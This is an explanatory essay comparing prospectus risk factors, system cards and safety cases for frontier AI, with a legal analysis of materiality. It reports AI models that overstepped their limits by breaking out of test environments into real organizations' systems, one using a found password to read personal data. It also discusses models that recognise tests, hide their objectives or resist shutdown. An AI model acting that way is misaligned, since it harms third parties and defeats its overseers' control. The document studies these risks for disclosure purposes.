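# How AI companies disclose the risks of their models: prospectuses, system cards and the safety cases behind release decisions

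## The documents in which AI companies state risks

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish statements about the harm those models could do. Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a prospectus on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which it must tell investors what could make the shares lose value. For customers, researchers and regulators, a developer releases a system card with a new model, giving its test results, safeguards and risk judgments. The developer may also publish a risk report, which gives its argument for how much danger its models still pose. It may support a decision to train or release a model with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

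Securities lawyers shape a prospectus, while safety researchers do most of the work on a system card or safety case. Until recently, the two groups had little reason to read each other's documents. They now describe the same models, and sometimes the same events, in different terms.

### One hazard, told several ways

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), three of Anthropic's Claude models had compromised the systems of three real organizations during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player attacks a practice computer to find a hidden string of text. Anthropic ran the exercises with an outside testing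 partner, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet.

The first public account was an incident report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30. It describes what happened, how it happened and what the company was changing. Willison (2026) noted that six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed had gone wrong, about one in 23,500, four of them against the same organization. The earliest incident dated from April. According to CyberScoop, two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic contacted them, so outsiders could hardly have worked out what happened on their own.

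Three months later, Anthropic disclosed the hazard in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on page 48 according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*. The filing covers both past incidents and future risk. It says that four of Anthropic's models had reached outside systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them, stuck on an impossible task, used a password it had found to gain administrator access to a third party's system, then read an individual's personal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated wire story, reports these details and calls the failures "previously undisclosed". That can be true of only some of them, since the description matches incidents Anthropic had published in July.

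In a forward-looking statement, one about what may or will happen, Anthropic warned that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, might break into other computers "before effective intervention is possible" (quoted in NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*). The final harm in the warning is damage to Anthropic's own reputation, business and finances, because the passage is a risk factor, the part of a securities filing that tells shareholders what could make their investment lose value. By contrast, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety cases address significant harms to large groups of people, and expressly leaves out legal, financial and reputational risks to the developer.

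A system card would usually report the same hazard as the rate at which a model does the wrong thing when a test gives it the chance. Anthropic published this kind of evidence in a follow-up to the incidents. It rebuilt the episode involving one of the three models, Claude Mythos 5, as a simulation and tested two newer models in it. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at what Anthropic called "concerning rates". Both models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic was cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

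Caution is also warranted because a model that attacks only targets it takes to be simulated is only as safe as its ability to tell them from real ones. In the real incident, CyberScoop reported, Mythos 5 also detected signs that it was on the open internet but dismissed them, taking a system date in 2026 as proof that it was still in a simulation.

A safety case would have to state this as an argument. For tests like these, the claim might be that no model can affect a computer outside the exercise. The argument would be that the environment has no route to the internet, and the evidence would be a check of the network. The scope would be limited to exercises with that setup. Web access was on when it should have been off, and this format makes it easy to see that the whole argument depended on that setting.

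The table gives the circumstances in which companies write each document. SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

| Document | Writer and readers | When | What compels it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prospectus | The company and its lawyers, for buyers of its shares | Before the first public sale | Securities Act of 1933 |
| System card | The developer, for users, researchers and regulators | With a new model | SB 53 for the core contents; custom for the rest |
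| Risk report | The developer, for the public and for reviewers | At intervals, or after a major change | Mainly the developer's own policy |
| Safety case | The developer, for a reviewer and then for whoever decides | Before a major decision | Regulators in nuclear power and offshore oil; in AI, mostly the developer's choice |
| Incident report | The developer, for those affected and the public | After the event | Mostly voluntary; SB 53 requires reports to the state on certain grave incidents |

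SB 53 also requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, quotes this clause. Twelve companies had such a framework by December 2025.

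Developers have since separated the commitments the law requires from those they make voluntarily. Anthropic uses one framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers its obligations in California and under the EU Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its compulsory framework, but not necessarily if it departs from its voluntary policy.

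OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies risk assessments to models that the company has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to models used internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. One of the three Claude models in the July incidents was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release.

### From test evidence to revision

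The same steps lie behind all of these documents. Somebody runs a test, uses the evidence to make a claim about risk, and bases a decision on that claim. The company then publishes some version of this and has to revise it when it learns more.

Anthropic said in the prospectus, as reported by NDTV, that its investigation of the logs in the July case had found no sign of models seeking to evade human oversight or to coordinate with each other. It halted all its cybersecurity evaluations during the review, before it had reached that conclusion. It later suspended certain pre-release cyber tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model learns by trial and reward. Frontier frameworks are partly meant to set out in advance when a company must make such a halt. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight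 for halting development.

Publication followed within days of the review, but companies often publish only part of a document. Anthropic published an earlier risk report of more than a hundred pages with one appendix redacted.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its Risk Report's rating for misalignment risk, the danger from models acting against their developer's intentions. Anthropic cited "recent incident disclosures", yet added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The Next Web attributes the change to uncertainty and not new evidence, but the incidents surely were evidence, at least about how far to trust the arguments. Those arguments did not lead anyone to expect the break-ins, so they deserve somewhat less trust now, even if nobody can identify the step that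 failed.

The documents are also updated on different schedules. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 to the SEC on June 1. One of its models had broken into a real organization's systems in April, but Anthropic did not begin the log review that uncovered this until late July. The draft may have described such break-ins as a risk, but its writers did not yet know that one had happened. The public filing in October devoted more pages to risk than the confidential version that Reuters had seen. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic amended the prospectus again before the sale to add third-quarter results. The cover of the October version carries a warning that its information "is not complete and may be changed".

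### Materiality, basis for belief and updating

Three standards govern how much a reader can demand of these statements, and a used-car sale illustrates each. A fact is material when it is important enough that the law or a policy requires its disclosure, as with a crash that bent the car's frame but not a minor scratch. The basis for a belief is the facts and inquiry that support a statement of opinion. A seller who says "I believe the brakes are sound" lets the buyer assume that someone has checked them. Updating means correcting a statement that later events have made inaccurate, for example when the oil light comes on after the test drive but before the buyer pays.

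All of them apply to the July incidents. Six bad runs out of 141,006 look negligible as a rate but serious when the victims are listed, and each legal regime has its own test of which view counts. Anthropic's finding that its models did not try to evade oversight is only as reliable as its reading of the transcripts. The number of models involved went from three in July to four in October.

### Investor disclosure and the safety case

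The rules on disclosure to investors date from the aftermath of the 1929 stock market crash. In the Securities Act of 1933, Congress required sellers of shares to tell buyers what they need to know, rather than asking officials to decide whether the shares were a good buy. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and extended the duty to regular reports for as long as the shares trade. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 still reflects this approach. It had to state that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offense.

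Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. Buhl and colleagues explain that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following specific design rules, and that after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s critics objected that a company could follow all the rules without thinking through whether its plant was safe. The best-known turning point offshore was the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people. Britain afterwards required offshore operators to submit safety cases, which are also used in nuclear power and aviation. The operator must argue that the system is safe, and the system is assumed to be unsafe until that argument succeeds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how well the method's foundations carry over to frontier AI.

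Companies have an incentive to list many risks in a prospectus and fewer in a safety case. Anthropic's prospectus says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Such a statement can go a long way towards meeting a company's duty to investors, but in a safety case, left unanswered, it would be a reason to stop the release. Leaving a risk out of a prospectus may bring a lawsuit, while including it takes only a paragraph. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, observed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of them. Anthropic's risks took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket company SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out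 for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The writer of a safety case is tempted to leave risks out, because the developer usually wants the release to go ahead.

### Why they met in 2026

Until 2026, AI developers largely decided for themselves what safety documents to publish. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1 and made part of this practice a legal duty. On August 2, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's obligations on providers of general-purpose models, which gave the Code of Practice more weight. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public.

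The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18. That day Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above its marketed range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT. The underwriters, the banks that manage the sale, used their full option to buy another 147 million shares. The offering closed on November 20 with 1.127 billion shares sold for about $93.5 billion before costs, of which Anthropic received about $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private placement. The $107.3 billion reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) includes the private placement but not the underwriters' option, which brings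 the total to $119.5 billion.

Mascarenhas and Lipschultz call Anthropic's listing the first by a frontier AI lab. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were already listed and had frontier frameworks, but they have other large businesses to absorb a failure in AI. Anthropic's business is its models, so a dangerous model directly threatens its share price. Despite the long list of risks, investors sought nearly seven times the shares on offer, at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. Anthropic must now report regularly to its shareholders under the 1934 act. OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027, and until it files a prospectus, the public will learn about the risks of its models mainly from its safety documents and incident reports.

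## Which AI hazards count as material

Whether an AI hazard is material depends largely on whose losses matter under the law. American securities law protects people who buy shares, while California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act protect the public, so a hazard can be too small to matter under one law and alarming under another. A company and its regulators can therefore agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether anyone had a right to know about it.

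### What a reasonable investor would want to know

The investor's test comes from three court cases about a takeover, a merger and a cold remedy. In the takeover case, *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and proposed to absorb the rest. A shareholder sued, partly because the document asking shareholders for their votes had not mentioned that National's president chaired TSC's board. A lower court had held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this bar too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, or in other words would see it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made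 available".

TSC's shareholders already knew that National owned 34% of the company and had chosen five of its ten directors, so the Court would not declare the chairmanship material without a trial. But it added in a footnote that hiding the 34% stake would have been misleading whether or not National actually controlled TSC, because the stake so plainly suggested control. By the same reasoning, facts suggesting that an AI model could escape its developer's control may be material even if the developer honestly does not know whether it could.

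In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this standard to events that may never happen. Basic, a supplier to the steel industry, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. It argued that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court disagreed and held that materiality depends on balancing the probability of an event against its magnitude. It reasoned that being bought out is the most important event that can happen to a small company, so talks can be material even when they will probably fail. The Court also rejected some lower courts' concern that tentative news would mislead investors, because investors can understand that a proposed merger may fall through.

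*Basic* gives no formula for weighing probability against magnitude, and the Court expressly declined to address other kinds of speculative information, such as earnings forecasts. Lower courts have since used the approach well beyond mergers, but applying it to an AI catastrophe still requires some extrapolation.

Some users of the cold remedy Zicam blamed it for the loss of their sense of smell. Its maker argued that reports of side effects could not be material unless they were statistically significant, meaning too numerous to put down to chance. All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). The law firm Pillsbury explained in *high court rejects statistical significance as materiality test* that materiality depends on the source, content and context of the reports, together with what the company has said in public.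 The ruling let the shareholders' lawsuit go ahead without deciding whether they should win.

After *Matrixx*, an AI company cannot dismiss six bad test runs out of 141,006 as immaterial just because they are rare. The company's own logs are a strong source, the content is break-ins at real organizations, and the context is a business that sells AI agents to companies. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that investors' concern is "about what 'model misbehavior' means for whether or not they can scale". The article also reports that two customers, neither with a long-term contract, supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. An incident that hurt nobody could still be material if it drove one of those customers away.

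### What a catastrophe costs a shareholder

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its listing, and has a 2% chance each year of an incident that would remove 30% of its value. Both percentages are invented. The incident would cost shareholders $450 billion, so the expected loss is $9 billion a year, or 0.6% of the company's value.

A 2% chance of losing $450 billion is an expected loss of $9 billion, or 0.6% of the company's value. Many shares fall that much on an ordinary day, but $9 billion is also about twice Anthropic's revenue for 2025. A reasonable investor would probably care more about the 2% chance of the full loss than about the average. Because *TSC* concerns the omitted fact, materiality depends mostly on how far that fact would change the estimate. If news of an undisclosed break-in would lead investors to raise the chance from 2% to 4%, leaving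 it out would hide another $9 billion of expected loss.

A 0.6% chance of bankruptcy, which would wipe out the full $1.5 trillion, has the same expected loss as the incident, $9 billion. Replacing bankruptcy with human extinction doesn't change the figure, because a shareholder can lose no more than the whole investment.

This cap matters more as the odds rise. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from any developer's AI at more than 10%. A 10% chance of losing the whole company would mean an expected loss of $150 billion for shareholders. The expected death toll would be more than 800 million, but those deaths would add nothing to the shareholders' loss.

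Harm to outsiders also hurts shareholders through lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, but once damages exceed what the company and its insurers can pay, further harm adds nothing to shareholders' losses. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, according to CBS News, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Securities law gives investors information for deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. A danger they would face whatever they decided has little bearing on that choice. Shareholders would very much want to know about a threat to their lives, but selling their shares would not protect them from it. Nor would selling protect their other investments, which a large enough disaster would also destroy.

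### Laws that count harm to the public

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

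- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from information already available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

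The statute's definition is far more concrete than the investor's test, though it uses the word "material" without defining it. Because the harm must come from a "single incident", a model that contributed to 30 deaths in each of ten separate incidents would not qualify, nor would one that slowly harmed millions of people. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives more than 50 "fatalities" as an example of what it covers, but the statute also counts serious injuries, so an incident that maimed 60 people and killed none would meet the statute's numerical threshold.

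The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without a numerical threshold for harm. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice names four risks that providers must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks.

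The two laws differ most clearly on manipulation. A campaign that used a model to sway an election could pose a systemic risk under the European law without being catastrophic under the Californian one, because it might not physically hurt anyone. OpenAI's framework covers manipulation, but the company calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before it.

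### Thresholds that companies choose

Developers also decide for themselves which dangers deserve attention. In a frontier framework, a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. The threshold is defined by what a model can do or help someone do, whereas investors and regulators ultimately care about harm.

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model in the lowest tier offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts a minor boost. A model in the middle tier gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. A model in the top tier can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed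 a threshold without direct evidence that it had, because the company could not rule out the possibility.

The company chose both that caution and the tiers voluntarily. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also voluntary, and its changelog lists five versions between February and July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this fast, but outsiders cannot hold a company to a standard it is free to change. Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy covers only "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The company's June proposal for regulation, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), is similarly selective and would have developers test for four categories of risk, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control.

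A threshold is easy to apply, but the Supreme Court warned in *Basic* that making any single fact decisive must leave out some significant information or include some that is insignificant. A company would therefore be unwise to assume that a hazard is immaterial to investors just because the model remains below its threshold.

### Double materiality

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive uses a broader test, called double materiality. A matter is material if it affects the company's finances or if the company's activities significantly affect people or the environment. A company judges the severity of a harm by its scale, how widely it spreads and how hard it is to put right. For harm that has not yet happened, the company also considers likelihood, but severity takes precedence where human rights are at stake.

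In principle this removes the cap in the shareholder's calculation, since the 800 million expected deaths would count as deaths. But the directive was written with pollution and working conditions in mind, and its standards have no topic for dangerous AI, so a company would have to report the hazard as a matter specific to itself.

Far fewer companies now have to make the assessment. In early 2026 the EU adopted amendments that kept double materiality but limited the duty to European companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The directive was originally meant to cover large companies with as few as 250 employees. From the 2028 financial year, it also applies to groups based elsewhere if they sell more than €450 million a year in the EU and have a sizeable subsidiary or branch there. That sum is roughly a tenth of Anthropic's worldwide revenue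 in 2025, so the company may well qualify.

### Three hazards compared

The table applies all these tests to three hazards. Its entries are judgments about how each test would probably come out, since no court or regulator has yet ruled on such cases.

| Test | Near miss in internal testing | Slightly more help to weapon makers | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable investor | Material if it changes the company's prospects | Rarely material | Material, up to the value of the shares |
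| SB 53 | Reportable mainly if the model deceived its developer | Covered only if the help is expert-level | Covered above 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| EU AI Act and Code | Evidence for the risk assessment | Must be assessed, but probably acceptable | Must be assessed |
| Developer's threshold | Evidence that a model may have crossed one | Below the threshold | Covered, but the tiers are unsettled |
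| Double materiality | Weak case unless someone suffered harm | Possibly material because of severity | Material |

Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment and an engineer stops it before it accesses anyone else's computer. Nobody has lost anything, so this near miss matters only as evidence of future risk, but that evidence can be very important to an investor. Incidents at other companies can matter too. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic's prospectus warns that a safety incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

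SB 53 gives the same event much less weight. The law requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state. Three involve actual harm, and the fourth is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers need not report such behavior if a test was designed to bring it out. Anthropic says its models were not trying to evade oversight in the July incidents, so those incidents probably would not have qualified, even though they affected real organizations. A regulator relying on these reports could therefore miss a string of escapes that would worry investors. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which may partly fill this gap.

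One hazard is that models could give weapon makers slightly more help. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had sometimes knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways" during tests in which they operated a computer.

The tests can give very different results here, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.10% to 0.12%, which adds two expected deaths a year. If an attack traced to the model would remove 30% of a $1.5 trillion company's value, the same increase means an expected loss to shareholders of $90 million, or 0.006% of the company. No reasonable investor would notice a loss that small, but many people would think two expected deaths a year deserved at least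 a sentence of disclosure.

The public-safety laws might not cover it either. Small amounts of help may not be "expert-level", and OpenAI describes the European risk in terms of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". OpenAI's own lowest tier includes minor help to experts. Several small increases could add up without any one of them seeming important. OpenAI partly guards against this by measuring a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the one before, a long series of small increases might never reach the middle tier.

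**Loss of control.** Every test covers this hazard in some form, but the tests differ in when and why it counts. It matters to investors because it could cause large losses, so the prospectus warns that models could "resist shutdown" or resort to "blackmail". SB 53 covers a model that evades control only if there is a risk of mass casualties or great damage. Under double materiality, even a remote chance of losing control would be hard to leave out because the worst outcomes are so severe.

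For loss of control, developers' thresholds have a different weakness, because the tests become less trustworthy as the model becomes more dangerous. At OpenAI's highest tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out a model's evasion of human control. The draft prospectus conceded a similar problem, saying that models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A finding that a model is below the threshold deserves less confidence if the model might recognize the test. A company that treats an uncertain result as a crossing may be wrong, but that mistake is safer than missing a real crossing.

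### Whether to report remote catastrophes

The case for reporting extreme but unlikely risks follows directly from the test in *Basic*, under which the larger the event, the less likely it has to be before people should hear about it. Developers also hold most of the evidence, including the logs of internal tests. If a company waits until a catastrophe is probable, the warning may come too late to help.

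Nobody knows the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In a merger case, a court can judge how likely the merger was from board resolutions, instructions to bankers and the negotiations. There is no similar record for extinction, and readers can't tell from a bare statement that it "could" happen whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. But companies do have evidence about the steps that might lead to extinction, such as how often agents leave their test environments and how often models recognize that they are being tested. They can report that evidence without claiming to know how likely extinction is.

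Others argue that such warnings bury useful information. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz found much of the prospectus to be repetitive boilerplate. It mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thought the company was downplaying the danger "quite a lot". Hindustan Times noted that the draft called safety work "resource-intensive" but didn't give Anthropic's spending on it. That same month, the company had said elsewhere that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

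But extreme risks add little to the length of a prospectus. The Court in *TSC* was worried about burying shareholders in trivial information, and extinction is not trivial. If the serious warnings are hard to find, the company can cut the boilerplate or put those warnings first, as far as the rules on the form of risk factors allow.

Even so, the objection has some force against warnings that add nothing new. Anthropic's leaders have talked about catastrophic AI risk for years, so another warning that it exists does little to alter the total mix of information. The admission that models can detect when they are being tested is much more informative, because it gives readers a reason to discount the reassuring test results in the company's other documents.

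## Risk factors in prospectuses and annual reports

A company filing a prospectus chooses its own warnings, but the SEC sets many of the rules for presenting them. Those rules are in Regulation S-K, which covers the parts of a filing other than the accounts. Item 105 governs the risk factors, and Item 303 governs management's discussion of the results, where the company must disclose known dangers to its revenue or profit.

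### What the rules require

Under Item 105, a company must discuss the material factors that make its shares "speculative or risky". It must organize them logically, give each a heading that describes the risk, and explain concisely how the risk affects the company. The SEC discourages warnings that would fit any business, and a company that includes them must put them at the end, under "General Risk Factors". If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front. Anthropic's discussion is about six times the 15-page threshold.

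The rule is meant to draw out warnings that very few businesses could give, such as that a company's own product now does part of its safety research, rather than warnings that almost any business could give, such as that it might lose key employees. Companies must also explain how a risk affects them, which is why some AI risk factors describe a grave danger and then close with its effect on the business. In a passage quoted by Boston 25 News, Anthropic says that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and concludes that this "could adversely affect our business".

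Item 105 does not require a company to say how likely a risk is or what the company is doing about it. SEC staff often ask companies to remove reassurances from the risk factors section because they weaken the warning.

Item 303 requires more judgment. A company must describe known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results. If management concludes that an event such a trend or uncertainty could lead to is not reasonably likely to happen, the company need not disclose it. If management can't tell, it must assume that the event will happen and disclose it unless a material effect is not reasonably likely.

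Management at AI companies often can't tell whether a known risk will materialize. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its defenses against theft. According to Diario Popular, it warned that it might halt development again if its safeguards fell short of a model's new abilities. Anthropic may not know whether its next model will need such a halt, but under Item 303 it would still have to estimate what one would cost. For a company growing so fast, a month without a competitive new model could be very expensive.

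For ordinary business matters, the discussion of results can give investors specific amounts and causes, which safety warnings rarely do. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports on an amendment that Anthropic filed on November 2, which shows the company going from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

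### Who can sue, and for what

Section 11 of the Securities Act gives people who buy shares in a public offering an unusually strong claim. They can sue if the registration statement, of which the prospectus is the main part, contained an untrue statement of material fact when it took effect, or omitted a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep it from being misleading. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive. An honest mistake is no defense for the company, though its directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. For Anthropic, the relevant text is the version in force on November 18, including the changes in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before.

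If Anthropic's shares were worth $50 when a buyer sued, someone who had paid the offering price of $83 could claim up to $33 a share. Claims on all 1.127 billion shares in the offering could total about $37 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that the price fell for other reasons, and buyers would have to show that their shares came from the offering.

Annual reports carry weaker liability. Shareholders who sue over them usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, under which they must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). One of Macquarie's businesses stored heavy fuel oil, and an international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel threatened demand for it. Macquarie had not discussed the limit in its filings, and its shares fell about 41% after it reported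 a drop in storage contracts. Moab, an investor, argued that Item 303 had required the company to warn of the threat to demand.

All nine justices held that shareholders cannot sue under this part of the rule over a pure omission, even if the company had a duty to disclose. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert, but not if he says nothing about it.

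The Court contrasted this with Section 11, which does cover the omission of required facts. An AI company that said nothing about a material danger could therefore be liable to buyers in its public offering, but perhaps not to shareholders who relied on its later annual reports. The SEC could still take action over an omission in either the prospectus or an annual report.

Companies also have some protection from private lawsuits over statements about the future, under a safe harbor Congress created in 1995. It covers a statement that the company identifies as forward-looking and accompanies with meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It also covers a statement if the shareholder cannot prove that the company actually knew it was false.

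Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor, presumably because buyers know least about a company that has never reported to the public. The safe harbor therefore did not cover Anthropic's prospectus, though it can cover the company's later annual reports.

An older protection developed by judges, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, still covers public offerings. Under it, a company is not liable for a forecast if it included specific enough warnings alongside it. In a leading 1993 case, a federal appeals court considered bonds sold to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. In the prospectus, the issuer said it believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but also warned that the casino had no operating history and faced strong competition. The court ruled against the bondholders but noted that a vague, general disclaimer would not ordinarily be enough.

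Neither protection covers a false statement about the present or the past, such as a false account of what a company's models have already done. Proper warning protects the company only if the statement that proved wrong was a prediction.

### Warning of a risk that has already happened

A risk factor can mislead investors if it warns that a problem might occur without saying that it already has. In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private data to outside developers for about three years. Its lawyers warned internally that disclosure would attract regulators, who were then occupied with a similar scandal at Facebook. In April Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed a quarterly report saying that its existing risk factors, which warned that privacy and security problems could harm the business, had not materially changed.

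In *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, allowed shareholders to sue. It held that describing a risk as purely hypothetical can mislead investors if the risk has already occurred. Alphabet had fixed the flaw before it filed the report, but the court thought the fix did not make the problem immaterial, because the business depended on users' trust. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

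The same court went further in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023). Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders might improperly obtain or use its users' data. The shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the harm to its business came only later, when the scandal broke in 2018. The majority held that the warning could still mislead because it presented the misuse itself as something that had not happened. One judge dissented. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

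Other courts have been more lenient. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reasoned that readers take risk factors as warnings about the future and would infer little from them about the present. But most people who hear that a dam could leak would assume it isn't leaking now, though readers familiar with risk factors may not. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit, so its lawyers had good reason to follow the stricter view.

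### Anthropic's warnings, read for tense

The court decisions suggest classifying each warning in Anthropic's prospectus by whether it reports an event, describes a present condition or raises a possibility. The table classifies the passages that journalists have quoted or described. Many of them combine a present condition with a possible consequence.

| Subject | Event | Present condition | Possibility |
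| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risk | – | People inside the company share the concern | Catastrophe, particularly if AI is misused or given too much autonomy |
| Resistance to shutdown | Observed, according to Diario Popular | – | Models resist shutdown or resort to blackmail |
| Claude's role in development | – | Models write code and do safety research | A misaligned model corrupts that work |
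| Measuring alignment | – | Models have become better at hiding their objectives | Measurement gets worse |
| Pace of development | – | The company's indicators may lag | New models outrun evaluation and safeguards |
| Insurance | – | – | Insurers cannot cover a catastrophe |
| Break-ins | Four models entered outside systems | – | An agent does so before anyone can intervene |

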